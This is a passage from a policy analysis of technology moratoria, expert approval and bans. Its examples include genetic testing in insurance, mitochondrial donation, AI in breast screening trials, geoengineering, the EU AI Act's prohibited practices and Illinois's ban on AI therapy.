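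He also disputes that adverse selection is always bad for society. In his hypothetical example, 800 people have a 1% risk of dying each year and 200 have a 4% risk, so eight people die in each group. If insurers can use test results to price each group by its risk, half of each group buys a policy, and insurance covers eight of the 16 deaths. If insurers cannot use the results, they must charge everyone the same. Suppose 300 low-risk and 150 high-risk people then buy a policy. Fewer people have insurance, 450 instead of 500, but it covers nine of the 16 deaths because more high-risk people have bought it.

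The result depends on how customers respond to the new price. If only 200 low-risk and 125 high-risk people buy policies, insurance covers just seven deaths, and the restriction has done harm. Thomas argues that some restriction would probably increase the number of deaths covered, given plausible assumptions about demand. The example shows that a ban can be good for society even if it causes some adverse selection, though any particular ban may not be.

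There is still little direct evidence that people exploit their genetic test results when buying insurance. The Commons science committee found none in 2001, when genetic tests played a part in fewer than one in a thousand insurance cases. The UK government's 2026 review reports that the industry is largely content with the code and considers itself sufficiently protected. But Dixon, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom*, point out that the reports on the code cannot count people who, as the code allows, did not disclose a genetic risk.

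The insurers' concern could also become more serious as testing spreads. The National Health Service in England now does more than 870,000 genomic tests a year, and the government wants far more people to have them. Losses that were low when few people knew their genetic risks may not stay low when millions do. This is a good reason to keep measuring the losses, but not to let insurers use every test result in the meantime.

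### Australia's moratorium and its evaluation

Australian insurers could ask for genetic test results and use them to charge more, exclude a disease or refuse cover. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* reports that genetics professionals commonly advised people to take out life insurance before having a test. Some people declined the test. The country's law reform commission had recommended safeguards in 2003, but the industry did not adopt a moratorium until 2019.

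The Financial Services Council, an industry body, set the terms of the Australian moratorium. Insurers could ask for genetic test results only if an applicant wanted more than A$500,000 of cover for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness or A$4,000 a month for lost income. Above those limits, they could ask about any genetic test. Britain's limit for life insurance looks similar, but the only predictive result insurers there may ask for is the one for Huntington's disease, and only above that limit (*Uninsurable because of a genetic test*). The Australian moratorium also differed from the British agreement in that no government was a party to it.

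Researchers at Monash University evaluated the moratorium in a project called A-GLIMMER. In *Study protocol*, which set out their plans, they wrote that a major concern was that fears about insurance deter people from having genetic tests and taking part in research. In June 2023 they concluded that the moratorium was inadequate to prevent genetic discrimination. The Treasury held public consultations in November 2023 and September 2025, and Parliament passed a ban on 1 April 2026.

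The evaluators were not neutral. The Australian Medical Association (AMA), which had long wanted a ban, thanks Jane Tiller and her team at Monash for helping to get the law passed. Some other evidence for their concern also comes from Monash, where a study tested about 10,000 young adults for a high genetic risk of cancer and heart disease. When the researchers surveyed people who had signed up but dropped out, more than half cited insurance concerns, as one of the study's leaders wrote in BioNews. Some of these people might have dropped out anyway, so the survey cannot show how many more would have taken the test under a ban. But one in 50 of those tested had a very high risk of a disease that doctors could prevent or treat early, so some of the people who dropped out may have missed that chance.

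### What the Australian ban covers

The ban came into force on 8 October 2026 and has no financial limit. Life insurers may not ask for or use "protected genetic information" when deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a law firm's blog, this information includes test results and whether a person or a genetic relative has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to. An insurer cannot get around the rule by requesting an applicant's entire medical record or by having a contractor ask the questions. A customer who keeps a result private does not breach the duty of disclosure, so the insurer cannot later refuse to pay for that reason.

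Breaking the ban is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove intent. Insurers can also face civil penalties of up to A$1.65 million. Cueto (2026) reports in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission enforces the ban and that customers can take complaints to the financial complaints authority. Under the British code, by contrast, insurers report their own compliance data to their trade body.

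The law still lets insurers consider a diagnosed disease, even if the diagnosis relied on a genetic test. They can also ask which diseases an applicant's relatives have had. A healthy woman with a gene variant that raises her risk of breast cancer does not have to reveal it, but her mother's breast cancer may still increase her premium. If an applicant volunteers a favourable genetic test result, the insurer can use it with written consent, as long as this does not disadvantage the applicant. This helps people who have not inherited a disease that runs in their family.

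These boundaries will become harder to maintain. Dixon and colleagues note that one test can be both diagnostic and predictive. A woman with breast cancer may take a genetic test to help choose her treatment and learn that she has a higher risk of ovarian cancer. Britain's code depends on the distinction between diagnostic and predictive tests, and the government is setting up a group to review the definitions. The UK review adds that AI can make highly accurate health predictions from existing data without a genetic test. An Australian insurer that predicted a customer's illness from ordinary medical records would apparently not be using protected genetic information, although the customer might object for the same reasons.

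The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) says the ban will have a statutory review every five years. The ban stays in force after each review unless Parliament changes it, whereas a moratorium's protection ends when the moratorium does. People can therefore take a test without wondering whether the rules are about to expire.

### Seven months without certain experiments

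In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year on how to deal with the dangers.

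About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could go ahead in laboratories whose safety measures matched the risk of each experiment, but that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experience and further studies made the feared accidents seem less likely.

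The biologists ended their pause quickly partly because they limited their meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Most of the people who decided that the work could resume also wanted to do it, as did many of those who had asked for the pause. They deserve credit for stopping before anybody had been hurt, but they gave the wider public almost no part in the decision.

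In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments in the second-highest of four safety classes, and people who lived nearby demanded a moratorium. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to such work. The city manager appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and, as chair, a former mayor who ran a heating oil business. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months while the council extended the halt. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research with stricter precautions than the national guidelines required, and in February the council put the board's main recommendations into a city ordinance.

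The Cambridge board had much more influence than the panels on genetic testing, probably because the city council had to make a decision and had asked for the board's advice, and the laboratory could not start work until the board reported. But the board did not choose its question, which was limited to the danger to public health.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

In the European Union, a company needed approval for each genetically modified crop before anyone could grow or import it. The EU stopped granting approvals after October 1998. Public opposition had grown since the first shipments of modified soya arrived from America in 1996, soon after the "mad cow" disease crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them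 through the food supply.

No law imposed this halt, and the EU later denied before the World Trade Organization that there had been one. But the five governments had stated a condition for ending it that anyone could check. The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and they applied from April 2004. The next month the European Commission approved imports of a modified sweetcorn for food. Pressure from abroad probably helped too, since the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

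During this time, Britain ran an unusually large experiment. Farmers grew modified and conventional crops side by side in about 200 fields, while researchers counted the weeds and insects. The results, published in October 2003, varied by crop. Researchers found fewer weeds and insects among the modified beet and oilseed rape than among the conventional versions, but more among the modified maize. These differences came largely from the weedkillers that farmers used on each crop.

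The moratorium ended as planned once the EU met the governments' condition on labelling, but the new rules did not settle whether Europe should grow modified crops. Many governments still objected to the crops themselves, though shoppers could now avoid modified food by reading the label. Approvals for cultivation remained extremely rare. In 2015 the EU let individual countries refuse to grow modified crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them quickly did so for all or part of their territory.

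### Moratoria that lead to a decision

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Exit condition | Who ended it | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British insurers, from 2001 | Dispute over the Huntington's approval and insurers' use of unapproved tests | Predictive tests, up to financial limits | A date, which the parties kept moving and then dropped | Nobody; it became an open-ended code | Studies suggested small effects on prices; the government has yet to measure how many people avoid tests |
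| Australian insurers, 2019 to 2026 | Long-running concern that people were avoiding tests | All genetic tests, up to financial limits | None that bound the government | Parliament, with a ban | A university team evaluated it and found it inadequate |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975 | Scientists' own fears of an accident | Two kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the risks or adequate safeguards, with a meeting to discuss them | Scientists at Asilomar | They graded experiments by risk and designed safeguards |
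| Cambridge, 1976 to 1977 | Harvard's plan for a new laboratory | Riskier experiments within the city | A report from the review board | City council, with an ordinance | Residents questioned scientists for months |
| EU crops, 1998 to 2004 | Public opposition and distrust of food regulators | New approvals | Rules on labelling and tracing | European Commission, under the new rules | The EU wrote new rules; Britain ran field trials |

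In Cambridge and among the biologists, researchers who wanted to use the technology were eager for the halt to end because they could not start their experiments until someone had answered the safety question. That gave them a strong reason to supply evidence and attend meetings. British insurers behaved this way only until about 2001. Once they had stopped caring much about genetic tests, nobody with influence needed a decision, and extending the moratorium was easiest for everyone involved. A halt is therefore more likely to lead to a decision if somebody loses by waiting. The danger is that the people who lose by waiting also have the most influence over the answer, as they did at Asilomar.

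Setting an end date for a moratorium works poorly unless someone has to finish a piece of work by then. In Britain, ministers could respond to each deadline by setting another. The review board in Cambridge had to answer a question and report to a council that would then vote. A legislature that suspends a technology such as facial recognition can do the same by writing down the question, who must answer it and who will decide. It should also settle what happens if the date passes without a decision. If a British moratorium had expired without a replacement, insurers would have been free to use genetic tests again, which would have hurt people who had trusted the moratorium. The opposite default would have kept the restriction in place until ministers had made a case for lifting it.

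The two insurance cases also show how much depends on measuring a moratorium's effects. Australia's moratorium was newer and looser than Britain's, but researchers studied whether it worked, and Parliament could act on their conclusion. In its 2026 review, the British government could cite only anecdotes about people who delay tests because of insurance. It promised to look for systematic evidence before the next review, though officials could have begun collecting it in 2001.

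A moratorium can be a reasonable substitute for a decision. The British arrangement protects nearly everyone who takes a predictive test, seems to cost insurers little and can change as genetics advances. A law passed in 2001, when many experts expected genetic tests to transform insurance, might have given insurers more freedom than they have today. The arrangement may also fit David Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct.

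But an arrangement that nobody has to justify can also preserve old mistakes. The exception for Huntington's disease dates from GAIC's decision in October 2000, and within months the committee was worried about the evidence behind it. According to the Centre for Personalised Medicine's *The changing landscape of genetics and insurance in the UK* (2024), some people with the relevant genetic change may never develop the disease. Participants at the centre's workshop also described people who had tested negative and still faced higher premiums. In 2026 the government responded by promising to explain better why the exception exists.

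## Can an expert body approve or refuse a technology case by case?

The committee that approved genetic tests for British insurers was a weak example of case-by-case approval. Britain has stricter systems for mitochondrial donation (a fertility treatment) and changes to its breast screening programme, which may one day use AI. In both, supporters of the new technology have to produce evidence for it, and until they do, doctors carry on as before.

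### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Harmful variants in this DNA often cause severe and even fatal disease, according to McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*. Doctors in Newcastle developed pronuclear transfer to avoid this. They fertilise the mother's egg and move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's fertilised egg, whose own nuclear DNA they have removed. The child gets nearly all their mitochondria from the donor, and a daughter can pass them on to her own children.

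British law did not let clinics start a pregnancy with such an embryo. Two bodies did most of the preparatory work for deciding whether to change the law: the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent group that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
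| 2008 | Parliament | Ministers may propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, subject to a vote in both houses |
| 2011 to 2014 | Scientific panel convened by the HFEA | Three reviews found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for more experiments |
| June 2012 | Nuffield Council | Families could ethically use the treatment if research showed it to be acceptably safe and effective |
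| March 2013 | HFEA | Told ministers, after a public dialogue, that there was general support for the treatment |
| February 2015 | Parliament | The Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128; the Lords rejected a motion to delay them by 280 to 48 |
| December 2016 | HFEA | Agreed to cautious use after a fourth scientific review |
| March 2017 | HFEA | Licensed the Newcastle Fertility Centre |
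| 2018 | HFEA committee | Approved the first individual patients |

The vote on the regulations came seven years after the first change in the law, and the HFEA first approved a patient three years after that. The public dialogue included workshops, open meetings, a representative survey and a questionnaire that anyone could answer. More questionnaire respondents opposed the treatment than supported it, so the finding of general support came mainly from the other parts of the dialogue.

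In 2015 MPs voted on mitochondrial donation according to conscience rather than party. Fiona Bruce, a Conservative opponent, argued that society could not go back once it had allowed such a change. Laboratory evidence could not settle that objection, and the scientists on the panel had no better claim than anyone else to judge it. Parliament made that decision and left the HFEA narrower questions, such as whether a clinic was competent and whether a particular woman qualified. The HFEA still assesses every application individually, and only women at very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease are eligible.

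Ministers made the moral question easier by defining genetic modification narrowly. In 2014 the Department of Health accepted that mitochondrial donation changed what children inherit, but said it was not genetic modification because it left the nuclear DNA unaltered. Some scientists who supported the treatment still thought this definition misleading.

The Newcastle team published its first detailed results in July 2025. Seven women had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and Newcastle Hospitals reported that none showed signs of mitochondrial disease. Eight of 22 patients (36%) had become pregnant, compared with 16 of 39 women (41%) whose embryos the clinic had tested for harmful variants instead, according to LabOnline's *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation*. The comparison is rough because doctors offered mitochondrial donation to women for whom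 embryo testing was unlikely to work.

EMJ's *Eight Babies Born After Mitochondrial Donation in Groundbreaking IVF Procedure* reports that the treatment also reduced the harmful variants by 95% to 100% in six of the babies and by 77% to 88% in the other two. A small amount of the mother's mitochondrial DNA had evidently carried over with the nuclear DNA. The oldest child was just over two, so nobody yet knows whether this will affect the children later in life.

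Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* criticises the long silence before these figures were published. The Guardian revealed the first births in 2023, but Scientific American notes that few details about the children's health were available at the time. The families had a strong claim to privacy because there were so few of them. But a regulator that allows a new treatment one patient at a time is in effect supervising an experiment, and Parliament could not tell how it was going for seven years after the first approvals.

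Some clinics abroad have gone ahead with far less evidence. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes an investigation by the journal Nature. The investigation found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas offering the technique to women who have fertility problems but no mitochondrial disease. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400. In a 2023 study of this use, six of 25 women gave birth, but there was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have given birth without the treatment. Parliament approved the treatment for one purpose only, so a British clinic could not lawfully sell it for infertility, but British patients can still travel abroad for it.

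### AI in breast screening

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS on which screening programmes to introduce, change or withdraw. Ministers make the final decision and usually follow its advice. The committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* lists the 20 criteria it uses to judge proposals. The test must be safe, precise and acceptable to the people who take it. High-quality randomised trials should show that the programme reduces deaths or illness, and the benefits must outweigh harms such as false alarms and overdiagnosis (detecting disease that would never have hurt the patient). The programme must also be good value for money and "clinically, socially and ethically acceptable to health professionals and the public".

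These standards are high because screening involves large numbers of people who feel well, and most of them will never develop the disease. Even a low error rate can harm many people. The UK National Screening Committee repeated in *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (June 2026) that a promising technology is not enough on its own.

In British breast screening, two experts examine each mammogram (breast X-ray). AI could replace one of them, or sort the images so that only the riskier ones get two readers. The UK National Screening Committee asked researchers at the University of Warwick to review the evidence, and in 2021 it declined to recommend AI. According to its *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021), the evidence that AI would reduce work or missed cancers was of very low quality, and there were no good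 British studies. Nobody knew how well AI found cancers in different ethnic groups, or how human readers would behave when working with it.

Hologic, which makes mammography equipment, replied that an acute staff shortage made "business as usual" impossible, and urged the committee to allow AI to be introduced gradually, beginning with specific tasks. The committee doubted that gradual introduction would work, because each use of AI brings its own problems and needs its own studies.

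To change the committee's mind, AI must find at least as many cancers as current practice and be just as good at recognising a mammogram with no cancer, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023). If AI misses more cancers, more women will have advanced disease by the time doctors find it. If it raises more false alarms, more women will have biopsies and other tests, which take far more staff than reading X-rays does. The committee also sponsored a call for research to supply the missing evidence. It set no date for a new decision, promising to update its position only when new research materially changed the evidence and resources allowed. British insurers' moratorium on genetic tests, by contrast, had a date but no comparable standard for the technology to meet.

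### The Swedish trial and the British one

In MASAI, the first large randomised trial, researchers in Sweden assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening in which AI first rated the risk of each mammogram. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. False alarms affected 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without it.

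Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some may be harmless. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. In early 2026 the MASAI researchers reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They had designed the trial to show that AI was no worse on this measure, and it did.

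These results meet much of the committee's test, but they come from one AI product in one part of Sweden. Sweden also screens women more often than Britain does, every 18 months to two years rather than every three years. British studies have also been encouraging. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that, among 175,000 women, AI found more cancers than people did and raised fewer false alarms, though Google helped to conduct the research. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that Clarisse de Vries and her colleagues compared seventeen ways of adding AI to an existing screening service. The best used AI both to replace one reader and to provide an extra check.

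The ISRCTN registry entry *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes the design of EDITH, the British trial that the committee wanted. About 660,000 women will take part at some 30 centres, and the researchers will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three arrangements. On some days two people will read each mammogram, as now. On others, AI will replace the second reader. On the rest, AI will sort the images first, then one person will read those it rates as low-risk and two will read the others. At least one person will read every mammogram, and people will settle any disagreement. Utah began its trial of AI prescription renewals with much less relevant evidence and no such comparison group.

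The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a figure they took from MASAI. They will also check that AI leads to no more than two extra recalls for further tests per 1,000 women. About 2.1 million British women have breast screening each year, so results at these limits would mean roughly 2,100 more cancers found and 4,200 more women recalled annually.

An AI system that found exactly as many cancers as two people do, with much less work, would fail EDITH's test for finding more, but it could still satisfy the committee, which requires only that AI do as well as current practice. The committee would do well to decide how it will treat such an outcome before the results arrive, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours AI.

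The trial should also help the committee judge whether AI is acceptable to women. Everyone who attends a participating centre takes part unless she opts out. The researchers will record how many women opt out and ask some of them why. University of Warwick (2026) tells women that if they opt out after their appointment, AI may already have helped to read their images, which nobody can undo. A low opt-out rate would be weak evidence of approval, since some women will not have read the information.

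The EDITH trial started late. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in February 2025 that the trial would test five AI systems from that April. Zhang (2026), in the Xinhua news agency report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, says the first site, in Cambridgeshire, started only in November 2026. The NHS will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as the present method, so in December 2026 the committee's answer is still "not yet", as it was five years earlier. The main results are due around 2029, and the researchers cannot finish counting interval cancers before late 2031.

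If AI works as well in Britain as in Sweden, asking for proof first will mean that many women are diagnosed later than they could have been. The shortage of radiologists is another argument against waiting, although the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *Real potential but not a quick fix* that the AI tool will not meet the immediate need for more of them. The best argument for waiting is that a national rollout would be hard to reverse once the NHS no longer employed enough second readers. The trial also reduces the harm from delay, since about 440,000 of its participants should have AI-assisted screening while the committee waits for the results.

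### SPICE and its stage gate

Most people agree that screening should find dangerous cancers without too many false alarms. Approval is harder when they disagree about where a technology will lead, as they did about SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). This British project studied whether spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight. For its field trial, the team planned to hang a hose from a helium balloon and pump water one kilometre up, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*.

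Pumping water into the air carried little danger, but the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, was worried about how the public would see the trial. In 2011 it introduced a stage gate, a review at which a project must meet set criteria before it can go on. An independent panel assessed the trial against five criteria, most of which appear in slides published by the National Academies. The panel was satisfied that the trial was safe and complied with regulations, but it wanted more work on how the team explained the project, what the technology might later lead to, and how to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

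The council postponed the trial in September 2011, while campaign groups were calling for its cancellation, but never formally refused it. In May 2012 the team gave up, and its leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, gave two reasons, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. One was the lack of any international agreement on how to govern such research. The other was that two people involved had applied for a patent on the hose system before the project began, and the rest of the team learned of this only about a year in. They worried that somebody could use the patent for commercial gain.

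One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the uncleared gate was reason enough on its own to postpone the trial. The gate gave the council grounds to stop a safe experiment until the team had considered what it might lead to, which a review of safety alone could not have done. But none of the five criteria covered who would own the technology, and that question helped to end the trial. Neither the team nor a British funding council could fix Watson's other concern, the lack of international rules.

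The gate also applied only to the project the council funded. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government's permission. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition and sometimes been cancelled, while similar ones have gone ahead in less visible settings. If only open projects face review, a strict gate may favour people who tell the public less.

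### Norway's benefit test

Norway put some of these wider questions into law. As in the EU, its authorities assess the health and environmental risks of a genetically modified organism before approving it. Under the Gene Technology Act of 1993, they also consider sustainability, ethics and benefit to society (Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, 2018). Under the rules, assessors ask, among other things, whether the product is needed and whether something else would solve the problem better. In principle, Norway can refuse a safe crop because it would not benefit society.

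There is little evidence that this test has decided cases. An academic study, *Competing knowledge claims and GMO assessment by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board*, found that the extra criteria gave the authorities more room to turn applications down, and that the board had opposed many of them. But the board only advises, and at the time of the study the government's final decisions were still pending and it was uncertain whether the authorities would apply the criteria at all. In slides for the environment ministry, Linnestad listed health first among the main arguments for Norway's bans, which suggests that the bans rested in large part on ordinary risk assessment. The slides also recorded only four modified plants that Norway had actively approved by then, a tobacco and some lines of carnation. The carnations probably would not have passed if officials had demanded a large benefit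 to society.

People disagree about what counts as a benefit, which is part of the difficulty. A crop that survives weedkiller may save farmers money while shoppers gain nothing and neighbours object to the spraying. The board published a guide on how to apply the tests, but Inf'OGM's *Norway an upcoming revision of the GMO law* reports that there is still no consensus on it. It also matters who sits on the board. Linnestad wrote that the board should ideally reflect society, but Inf'OGM describes almost all of the board's 15 members as scientists and academics.

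### When the objection is moral

Expert approval works best when the product is well defined and people agree on what it should achieve. The screening committee can compare cancers found per 1,000 women, and the Newcastle doctors can measure how much faulty DNA a baby has inherited. But better measurements will not change the mind of someone who thinks nobody should make inheritable changes to an embryo.

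Britain had Parliament decide the moral question first, for a narrow purpose, and then let experts decide who qualified. This left the moral decision to people whom voters can remove. It also protected the HFEA, which could tell opponents that it was applying a law. But Parliament and its advisers took years to decide on one rare treatment, and no legislature could do the same for every new product. Norway asks officials to judge benefit and ethics in each case, which is quicker, but the judgement is harder for voters to see and easier for officials to avoid.

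Another problem with case-by-case approval is that each application may look reasonable on its own while the approvals together change something nobody has considered as a whole. For example, a committee that examines one patient has no reason to ask whether parents in general should be able to choose what their children inherit. Somebody else has to review the accumulated approvals, preferably a legislature with the authority to narrow or end the permission.

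### When the product changes after approval

A clinic that wanted to use mitochondrial donation for infertility would need new legislation, so the approved use cannot easily expand. AI products change much more often. In the 2021 consultation on breast screening, respondents agreed that algorithms are "short lived" because developers keep improving them. By the time the EDITH trial reports, developers will probably have replaced the versions that doctors began using in 2026.

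Each way of handling updates has a drawback. If the NHS allowed only the version that passed the trial, it would end up screening women with outdated software. If every update needed its own trial, no approval would arrive in time to be useful. Some respondents suggested testing new versions on a national collection of past mammograms, which would be fast. The committee supported the idea but pointed out that the same collection can be used only a limited number of times. A developer who tries many versions on the same images and keeps the best may have picked one that suits those images by luck, and that version may do worse on new patients.

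Monitoring an AI system in use is essential but slow. The NHS would soon notice a rise in recalls, but a cancer the AI had missed might not be found until the woman developed symptoms or attended her next screening three years later. EDITH's researchers plan to develop a way to monitor a national rollout. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets developers of medical AI submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Once it approves the plan, they can make those changes without applying again. This works for changes a developer can foresee, such as retraining on more images.

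An AI system's performance can also change without any change to the system itself. In earlier research on a British screening service, de Vries and her colleagues found that a software upgrade to the X-ray machines increased the number of women an AI system would have recalled. An approval for "AI in breast screening" would therefore be too broad. The approving body has to specify the AI version, the equipment and the task, and decide in advance which changes would require a new application.

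## Where has AI been forbidden in a field, and have the bans held?

A legislature that bans a use of AI has to define that use as precisely as a committee that approves one. If the definition is too narrow, people can switch to something nearly identical, and if it is too broad, the ban also stops uses that nobody minds. The European Union has banned a list of AI practices, Illinois has banned AI therapy, and San Francisco has banned its police from using facial recognition. Most countries negotiating over autonomous weapons also want binding rules, but have not obtained any. British police already use facial recognition, and the government is only now preparing a law on it.

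### The European Union's list

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain AI practices in every member state, and it binds both the developers who sell the systems and those who use them. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Organisations may not use AI to manipulate people into decisions that do them significant harm, or to exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty. They may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting. They may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras, or use biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation.

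The remaining three apply to particular fields. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use it to predict, based "solely" on profiling or personality, that a person will commit a crime. Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification (mainly live facial recognition) in public places unless one of several exceptions applies.

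The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police can still use AI to support an officer's assessment of a suspect if it already rests on facts that connect the person to a crime. The "principal basis" test gives American federal agencies similar freedom.

The exceptions for police were the hardest part of Article 5 to negotiate. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, would have let police use live facial recognition in three situations. National governments wanted to keep at least that much freedom, but in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions altogether. After three days of talks that December, Parliament accepted the exceptions in return for tighter conditions on them.

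Under the final text, police may scan a public place to find missing people, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or suspects in certain serious crimes. They may also scan to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. Police can use these exceptions only after their country has passed a law allowing it. They must then assess the effects on fundamental rights and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start scanning without permission, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the results.

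The governments had a reasonable case, since few people would want the police to leave a useful tool unused when someone has abducted a child. Opponents answer that a city has to install the cameras and software in advance, and that routine use then requires only a change in the rules.

Apart from these exceptions, the ban does not apply to national security or military uses, and it covers only live identification. Police who run recorded footage through the same software face lighter rules. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at Pride marches it had just prohibited. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5, but their argument depended partly on whether police would identify marchers live or from pictures afterwards.

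The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which mostly gave organisations more time to comply with other parts of the Act but also added to the list of forbidden practices. The new provisions prohibit AI systems that generate nude images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*). They have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the package, described the purpose of such apps as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, overwhelmingly women (European Parliament's *AI Act*).

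It is too early to say whether Article 5 has held. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, there had been no formal enforcement by April 2026, and national authorities could not begin checks until that August. The lack of fines could mean that companies have complied or that nobody has checked. Earlier experience with Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photos of faces from the internet, is discouraging. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 under older data protection law, and the company replied that the fine was unenforceable because it had no business in the EU.

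### AI therapy in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Its stated purpose is to protect people who seek therapy from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The Act defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, and allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise it.

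The law also bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and requires them to review any treatment plan it drafts. They can still use it for scheduling, billing, keeping records and analysing anonymised data, according to Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*. Clients must give informed consent for the tasks that involve information about them, according to Ceriotti and Fowler's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*. The state's professional licensing department can investigate suspected violations, hold a hearing and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

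The definition is weakest for general chatbots. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A person in Chicago can still tell ChatGPT about a panic attack and get advice on breathing. Arguably the chatbot is then providing a service to improve someone's mental health, but its developer doesn't offer it as therapy, and a licensing department is used to pursuing people who claim to be therapists. In practice the ban mainly covers products that present themselves as therapy.

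The first signs of the law's effect fit that reading. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Ash, a mental health support app, had stopped serving people in Illinois. Its developer complained that the law shut out apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to do harm. Another company, Earkick, stopped describing its chatbot in medical terms and said it was "for self care".

The developer of Ash had an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit. In a survey by RAND researchers in early 2025, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used AI chatbots for mental health advice. Most of them had presumably used general chatbots, which the Illinois law barely restricts. But people are likely to trust a product more if its maker calls it a therapist, and they may put off seeing a human one. A rule about what companies can call their products is also much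 easier to enforce than a rule about what people discuss with a chatbot.

Nobody has yet shown whether the law has changed how people in Illinois use chatbots or affected their wellbeing. Even if large trials found that a chatbot worked as well as a therapist, nobody in Illinois would have the power to approve it without a new law. In a trial at Dartmouth College, published in March 2025, adults with depression who used a specially trained chatbot called Therabot improved much more than adults on a waiting list, but the trial was small and did not compare the chatbot with human therapists.

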